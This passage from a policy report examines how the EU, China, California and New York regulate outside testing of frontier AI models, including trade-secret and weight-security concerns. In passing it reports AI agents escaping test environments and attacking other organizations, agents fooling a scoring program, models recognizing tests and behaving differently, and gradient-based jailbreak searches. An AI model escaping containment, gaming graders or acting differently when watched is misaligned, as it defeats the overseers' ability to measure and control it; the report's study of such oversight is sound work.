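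The report is due by the day of release, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve it. A developer that officials consider to be acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim version explaining its decision to proceed. Officials may therefore not read an outside evaluator's findings until customers have been using the model for three weeks.

The EU rule is in effect an audit requirement tied to release. An evaluator can't block a release. The developer must hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, but it writes the criteria itself and only has to justify them to the AI Office.

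The duties after release are stricter in some ways. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version of a model and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. METR and Redwood's reviewers had no such protection when they examined the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

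The Code requires less for internal use. Developers must run lighter tests throughout a model's development, but these can be automated and don't require outside evaluators. The rule on external evaluators wouldn't have applied to the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face incident.

### Signatories and refusals

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are not on the list.

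Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). The Code does go beyond the Act on outside evaluators, which Article 55 doesn't require. But Meta must still evaluate any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU, and the Commission will probably use the Code to judge whether Meta's own methods are adequate.

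### The Commission's power to test models itself

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the documents it has collected are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July. If an evaluation calls for it, officials can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including all the access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging of their tests, which keeps the developer from training later models on the questions. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts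 they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a developer to reduce the risk if an evaluation raises serious concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The July regulation also lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. Failing to reduce a systemic risk is itself a breach, so both conditions will often be met together. Officials don't have to persuade a judge first, whereas they would under Anthropic's draft bill in the United States. But developers have no general duty to hand over a model before release, so the Commission could use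 this power before release only if it already knew about the danger.

### Enforcement so far

Before August, the Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic it still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. UK AISI had already tested that model, even though Britain, unlike the EU, had not passed a law. The British testers were probably ahead because they had more technical staff and had worked with the companies for longer.

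The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some questions concerned independent external evaluations (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

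In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had attacked other organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources as saying that officials plan to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The case could settle how far the Act applies to a developer's internal research. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

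By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a model evaluation of its own, but it has been preparing. It added 38 people to the AI Office, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, and is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Most leading American developers have signed on to a rule on outside evaluators and kept releasing models, so they can evidently tolerate it. Its effect is harder to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already using outside testers before they signed. The companies' confidential replies to the AI Office, which include how often they relied on an exemption, could settle the question.

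The European experience also provides little evidence on whether required testing delays releases, because the Code sets no waiting period and a developer can run outside tests alongside its own. Evasion is easier to observe. Meta did not sign the Code, and a company can avoid the Act altogether by not offering a model in the EU. Withholding a model means losing European sales, but Europeans would still be exposed to harm that crosses borders, such as a cyberattack using a model sold only elsewhere.

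### China's check before a service opens

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people, which in practice covers almost any general chatbot. The company does the assessment itself or hires an outside firm, and sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials then question the model themselves. The procedure is called a filing but works as an approval requirement, because a company can't lawfully open its service until the regulator accepts the filing.

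A national standards committee set out the test method in February 2024, and a national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because the assessment supports their filing. Under the 2024 document, a company prepares three banks of questions and draws random samples from them:

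| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5 percent refused |

The last bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. Supporters of testing elsewhere could borrow the idea for other subjects. If a test counts only harmful answers, a model can score well by refusing too much. A limit on refusals would show when a developer had made its model safe at the expense of its usefulness to biology students, for example.

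The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group concerns violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the state, and the others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. It also advises companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no question bank or pass rate for those abilities, so a model could pass the whole assessment and still be very good at hacking.

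Chinese authorities have paid more attention to such dangers since then but have mostly not made testing for them mandatory. In September 2025 the standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that discusses loss of control and misuse of knowledge about weapons. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to strengthening AI risk assessment and safety supervision but do not set out a procedure for testing models.

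China has nevertheless applied its check on a large scale, and its regulator had accepted 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Companies that build an app on a model that has already passed can use a simpler registration, so officials don't have to test the same model repeatedly. A licensing body elsewhere could offer a similar registration for apps built on approved models.

The evidence on whether China's rules delay releases is mixed. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that one company had failed its first review without a clear explanation and that the process had taken months. But DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones, so the rules haven't kept Chinese developers from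 competing. A dangerous-capability test would probably be slower, because running a simulated network attack like UK AISI's takes far more work than putting 1,600 questions to a chatbot.

Companies also have several ways around the check. The 2023 rules don't cover internal use or services unavailable to the public in mainland China, so a developer can launch abroad first. A company that knows the test format can train its model for the questions or filter its output. That may be enough for a regulator concerned mainly with what users read. A filter would do little about a dangerous ability, because someone who obtained the weights could run the model without it.

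## Publishing developers' own tests instead

California and New York require less of developers than the EU does. Their laws let a developer test its own models, but it must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, a summary of its test results and a note on whether outsiders took part. It must also report serious accidents and may not mislead the public about any of this. Many supporters see disclosure as a substitute for compulsory outside testing, at least until testing methods improve.

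### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the same computing threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. Most of the duties apply to large developers, whose revenue (including that of affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

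A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights, manages the risks of internal use and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The company has to describe its approach to each topic, but the law doesn't prescribe one, so a company could probably comply by explaining that it rarely uses outside evaluators.

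The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators can satisfy that clause by saying so. A system card can serve as the report, so companies that already publish one have little extra work.

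SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request an unredacted audit report. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, though the attorney general could presumably demand the full text in an investigation.

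Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. These summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't specify what they must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests covering a model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safeguards around it and who oversees it.

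Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which may reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so one that lied about its model's risks would break the law without facing this fine.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten text became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, including the line on third-party evaluators. The two laws differ mainly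 in how they handle incidents and enforcement:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
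| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |

New York's new office may matter more than the higher fines. Large developers will pay for it, and the law includes rulemaking authority, so the state could ask for more detailed reports without passing another law.

Legislators dropped an audit clause from the RAISE Act, but accounts differ on when. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill required audits and that an earlier amendment removed them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the duties in the text Hochul signed in December. Either way, the final law requires no audit, because the March amendment repealed the December text. A later bill in the New York State Senate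 would require large developers to hire a verifier each year to check whether they follow their frameworks.

### The case for disclosure first

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how SB 53 applies this approach. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the technical expertise, and public bodies check their claims.

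The approach responds to what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If legislators write detailed rules now, they may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. A disclosure law is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later.

Anthropic made a similar argument in July 2025, when it proposed transparency rules for the largest developers. It expected that agreeing on safety standards and evaluation methods could take months or years, and wanted disclosure in the meantime. It warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of prescriptive technical rules, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

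Disclosure also adds little work for developers or the state. The preamble to SB 53 notes that the major developers had already adopted published frameworks as a best practice, though not all of them reported consistently. The law therefore mostly holds the less consistent developers to a standard that others had set. The state doesn't need to hire testers, and releases don't have to wait for them.

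The immaturity of testing science is a weaker reason than it seems for publishing developers' own tests instead of requiring outside ones. If nobody can yet test models well enough to justify a compulsory outside test, a developer's own results are equally doubtful, and publishing them doesn't make them more reliable. An outsider could at least repeat the tests the developer already runs.

The California report also warned that "transparency alone is insufficient," citing tobacco companies that had misled the public about the available evidence (quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification, since the state receives reports but has no right to test a model.

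Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. They are not quite independent judges of the idea, because their co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also co-led the California report and has since joined Anthropic.

### The first year of SB 53

By September 2026 twelve developers had public safety frameworks, some in several versions, and most major releases came with system cards. But California won't publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

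The first public dispute began within six weeks. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had rated a high cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, at that risk level, the framework called for extra safeguards against models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

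OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The company's defence rested on its own reading of a rule it had written and its own measurement of the model. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and California has announced no penalty under the law.

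The Hugging Face breach exposed a bigger gap. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other from loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines on the same scale as the FRONTIER Act does. The July attack fell far short of these thresholds.

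The fourth kind of incident involves a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The clause excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion might not have applied because OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. The state would still have had to decide whether agents that mostly tried to fool a scoring program had deceived OpenAI. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered any of the three state reporting laws. If it didn't, New York's shorter deadline would make no difference.

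California therefore learned of its most serious case because the companies involved made it public. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation, and OpenAI has asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Frameworks that change

A framework constrains a company only as long as the company chooses not to change it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what they had changed. The study examined twelve revisions by seven developers, commitment by commitment, and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who had to act or how binding the commitment was.

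Companies had published some account of eight of those revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64 percent of these changes, a reader of the account alone would not have learned that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Under a more lenient count that accepts a general mention of the type of commitment, the figure was 30 percent. Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies left 70 percent of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

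In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version, which predates SB 53, left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and its twelve-item list of changes did not mention this.

Unidentified changes were slightly more common in the five revisions after SB 53 took effect (67 percent) than in the three before it (60 percent), but eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. Many of these changes are probably lawful, because SB 53 requires a company to justify a material modification but not to list every commitment it altered. xAI's case looks more doubtful. Zhu found 44 material changes in its framework between December 2025 and June 2026 and no published account of them. If xAI was above the revenue threshold and the revision was material in the law's sense, it had to publish a justification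 within 30 days. Zhu doesn't accuse any company of a breach.

Zhu's percentages call for some caution because one person designed the scheme and settled the disputed cases, and AI models made all the independent checks. Those checks agreed well on whether a change was material but poorly on whether a company had fully or only partly announced it. Weaker wording also doesn't prove that a company's practices weakened. But the general direction fits other evidence. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine AI companies on safety, recently warned that many of them were quietly walking back their commitments.

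### What readers can't tell from a published test

A reader can't judge a system card's list of failed attacks without knowing what time, tools and access the testers had, but SB 53 requires only a summary of the assessment and its results. Legislators left out the more detailed testing disclosures that SB 1047 would have required, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

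Requiring developers to publish only their own tests can reward weak testing. A company that spends two months drawing out a dangerous ability has to publish that finding, while a rival that stops after two days can truthfully report that it found nothing. An outside evaluator could avoid this problem by running the same tests on both models, as UK AISI does when it tests several companies' models on the same simulated network.

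A bad test result doesn't have to stop a release. Releasing a model that the developer's framework forbids would be a violation, as under the FRONTIER Act, but the developer may change the framework. It could raise the threshold one day, release the model the next, and publish the new text with a justification up to 30 days later. It would risk breaking the ban on misleading statements if it told the public in the meantime that it was following the old version, but it might break no rule if it said nothing about the threshold.

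### Published claims as evidence

Supporters reply that a company is easier to hold to a public promise than to a private one. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its framework faced bad publicity. Now it can face a lawsuit, and its staff have legal protection if they report a violation to the attorney general. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project found the apparent mismatch within days of the release by comparing two public documents, which it could not have done if OpenAI had kept either one private.

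Liability works best against outright lies, because the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects honest mistakes, but also many results from poor tests. A vague framework also gives a developer more room to argue that it complied. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the state to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases unless there is strong outside verification.

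The reply about later verification is stronger. An auditor needs a written standard to check against, and disclosure laws create one. The Illinois audits will check compliance with duties that closely resemble California's, according to DLA Piper (2026). Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that audits could return in California under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

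That standard is useful only if earlier versions stay available. Anthropic's compliance framework, a separate document that tracks SB 53's requirements, lists the changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the list. An auditor who saw only the current text would likewise mistake any unannounced change for part of the original promise. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction. Publishing a version with every edit marked, as Anthropic already does for most revisions of its main framework, would do this with almost no extra work.

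## Weight security and trade secrets

Developers leave some details out of their published reports because attackers or competitors could use them. An outside tester needs some of those details, and sometimes needs a version of the model that is never released to customers. Developers object that each outside party with such access gives thieves another way in and adds people who could leak something. Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can turn away a tester whose security it doubts, a choice that a legal duty would take away.

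The objection covers two losses. Someone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can run it without safeguards, and the developer can't get it back, so much of the harm falls on the public. Leaked training methods can help a competitor catch up, which mainly hurts the company, although officials who see AI as a race with China would count that as a public loss too.

The risk one more tester adds depends on how many organizations already have the same access. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1 percent chance of a leak in a year and that leaks are independent. If 50 organizations can use a model, the chance of at least one leak is about 39.5 percent, and a 51st raises it to 40.1 percent. If only two organizations hold the weights, the chance is about 2 percent, and a third raises it by about half, to 3 percent. Developers sometimes let dozens of partners use a model before release,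 but they share the weights of their best models with very few. The objection is therefore much stronger against handing over weights than against letting a tester query the model.

### What each level of access reveals

Security researchers call a test "black-box" if the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs, and "white-box" if the tester can also see everything inside. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the first detailed case for going beyond black-box tests of AI models. They also describe a middle option, in which a tester can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights. By their account, this allows every testing technique that full access allows, and full access adds only the ability to copy the weights.

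| Access | What a tester can find | What could leak | Do the weights leave the developer's computers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | Abilities and weaknesses that show up in the model's answers | Answers that a competitor could use as training material; news of an unreleased model's abilities | No |
| Version with safeguards removed | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Use of the dangerous abilities by a dishonest tester or an intruder | No |
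| Visible reasoning | Whether a poor result reflects refusal or inability; signs of dangerous plans | Reasoning text that competitors could train on | No |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's examples) | Abilities that safety training has hidden | Examples and methods that strip out safeguards | No, if the tester works through an interface |
| Readings from inside the model | Weaknesses and hidden behaviour that answers alone don't show | Design details, and possibly parts of the weights | Not directly, but a tester might reconstruct some of them |
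| Internal documents | Flaws in the developer's own tests; gaps between policy and practice | Training methods, filter settings and known weaknesses | No |
| The weights themselves | Everything that fine-tuning and inside readings show, without the developer watching | The whole model | Yes, if the tester takes a copy |

The second row is the riskiest of those that involve no transfer of weights. An intruder who reaches a version without safeguards can use it for an attack immediately, but the developer can cut off the access, which it can't do with a stolen copy.

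Readings from inside the model include the probability it gives to each possible next word. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used these probabilities to recover the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They did it through an interface open to paying customers, so a ban on outside testers would not have prevented it. The recovered layer was a small part of each model, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access increases a tester's ability to work out the rest.

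### How much deeper access matters

Black-box testers can show that a failure exists, but they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals helps because a tester can calculate how each small change to an input would change the answer, and a program can then use those calculations to search for a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on open models, then found that they also worked on the closed ones.

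Inside access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent, which failed attacks can't do well. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. The auditor could compare many answers, but finding nothing in the model's internal state that distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence that it doesn't. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading internal states are imperfect.

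Fine-tuning matters most for dangerous-capability tests. Safety training often hides an ability without removing it, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can bring the ability back. A tester who can't fine-tune the model may therefore underestimate what a thief could do with the stolen weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit because a system's answers are direct evidence of how it behaves. It adds that black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This argument is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access when an audit needs to be more thorough.

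The evidence for white-box testing comes mostly from open models. Charnock and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried it on a closed model, so its value for the leading models was a reasonable extrapolation. They think companies could clearly provide an intermediate level of access, which would let testers fine-tune the model and see word probabilities and the responses of its safety filters. They also think this access is unlikely to pose significant security risks.

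Deeper access also does little to help evaluators who lack time to use it. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and add that testers with so little time can hardly use extra information. A company worried about secrets might reasonably prefer to extend the testing period before sharing more documents.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, connect access to the confidence that an audit can justify. They propose four assurance levels:

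| Level | Length | Access | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, reasoning, switchable filters, a few internal documents | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's insides, extensive documents, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any concern | Possibly early 2027 |
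| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and sites, several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

At the first level, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust, so they can't detect deliberate concealment. At the second, they rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the second level still needs better protection for intellectual property, among other things, so how thorough an audit can be depends partly on its security arrangements.

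The case for deeper access has since become stronger for another reason. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave well during the test and differently afterwards, and a tester who sees only its answers might not notice. Apollo sells evaluations, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has some co-authors who work for evaluators, so they have an interest in broader audits. Their technical arguments don't depend on that interest, but their reassurances about security deserve more caution.

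### A leak through an evaluation contractor

In April 2026, a small group of outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although the company had restricted the model to selected partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. They guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming pattern, which they knew from a data breach at another company, Mercor.

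Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. The group had reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The press has reported that people used the model, but not that they took its weights.

The incident supports the objection, since outsiders got in through an evaluator's access. But Anthropic had chosen the contractor, so the right to refuse a tester did not prevent the leak. The worker's permissions also seem to have been too broad, because Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the breach to a gap between Anthropic's controls and the contractor's. A separate account for each model, expiring when the work ended, would probably have closed much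 of that gap.

About 50 organizations already had permission to use Mythos Preview to strengthen their defences. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate by David Lindner, a security executive at the software company Contrast Security, that thousands of people across those companies could reach the model. Lindner called a leak "bound to happen". A handful of government testers would have added little to the number of people with access. Fortune had learned of the model's existence earlier, when Anthropic left details in a publicly accessible database.

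Developers also lose secrets through their own staff and systems. Brundage and colleagues note thefts of research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies, and think there are probably more undisclosed cases. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another. An evaluator that works for several developers could still accidentally reveal one client's methods to another.

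Outside partners can also cause a different kind of accident, in which the model gets out of the test environment. One partner built all four evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026).

### Testing on the developer's own computers

The most important safeguard is to leave the weights with the developer. Testers can work through an interface while the developer limits what each account can access, logs its activity and closes it on an agreed date. Designing an interface that is both flexible and safe is still a research problem. Casper and colleagues point out that seeing a few weights may tell a tester almost nothing, while some other data from the model would let the tester reconstruct many of them. They suggest a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request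 and a third party settles the dispute. A testing law could include such a procedure, which would replace some of the protection developers lose when they can no longer refuse access.

A tester who needs more than an interface allows can work at the developer's offices. International nuclear inspectors have long worked on site at facilities far more sensitive than an AI company. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had Anthropic laptops, desks and access to internal systems, on roughly the same terms as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits.

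Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows more to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. This responds to the objection that testing would expose trade secrets. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements with Anthropic for now. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

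OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators are narrower than Anthropic's with METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Two companies with similar secrets thus still disagree about how much they can safely share.

Testers also have secrets to protect, so the European Commission can require a developer to turn off its logs during a test. Secure enclaves are a technical alternative. They process encrypted data in a sealed part of a computer chip, which in principle hides the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer. Charnock and colleagues report that such tools are still cumbersome and inefficient for very large computations.

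### Redaction and the law on secrets

Confidentiality agreements and redaction mainly protect trade secrets. Financial auditors routinely see their clients' secrets under similar confidentiality duties, and a company keeps trade-secret protection for information it shares in confidence. Deciding who controls what a tester may publish is harder. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what reviewers published because they feared for their trade secrets. One person familiar with past reviews said information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks.

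Anthropic's agreement with METR handles trade secrets fairly well. The company can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks or incidents. METR can also publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers, so readers at least know there is a dispute. In a compulsory scheme, a regulator could read the unredacted text and settle the dispute.

If the tester is a government agency, public law adds some protection. Executive Order 14409 makes early access subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The order leaves the details for later, including how officials must protect weights and trade secrets, as a legal commentary on Mondaq notes. The framework is still unpublished, so outsiders can't judge those protections.

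The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from people who request government records. A company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information unlawfully.

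The Constitution may also entitle developers to compensation if the government discloses their trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets in pesticide data as property. It held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data that a company had submitted under a statutory promise of confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it had submitted without that promise. A testing law that expressly promised confidentiality would therefore strengthen developers' claims to compensation.

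The Trade Secrets Act covers federal employees but generally not private contractors, so the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would need their own legal duties and penalties. Developers could sue a verifier that misused their secrets, but a small firm could not cover the loss of a model worth billions. The Trade Secrets Act also does little to stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into an agency's computers, since it punishes officials who disclose secrets.

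The legal protections are adequate for most trade secrets if Congress extends similar duties to private evaluators. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit what a tester publishes, but companies should still give the tester the evidence, since they could otherwise hide a dangerous training method by calling it proprietary.

### When officials want a copy

Weights need stronger protection because a penalty after a theft doesn't bring them back. But Warner's July bill would give officials access to them, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let officials ask for the weights themselves. The second is riskier, because officials could exercise a right of access at the developer's offices, while a duty to hand over the weights would probably put a second copy in government hands.

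Security clearances reduce the risk from insiders but not from intruders. Clearances and classified networks did not prevent the loss of hacking tools from the NSA, the agency that would receive models under Warner's July bill and Gottheimer's bill. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools widely attributed to the agency, and the WannaCry attack of May 2017 used one of them to disable computers in hospitals and companies around the world. A government store of several companies' unreleased weights would be at least as attractive a target as those tools.

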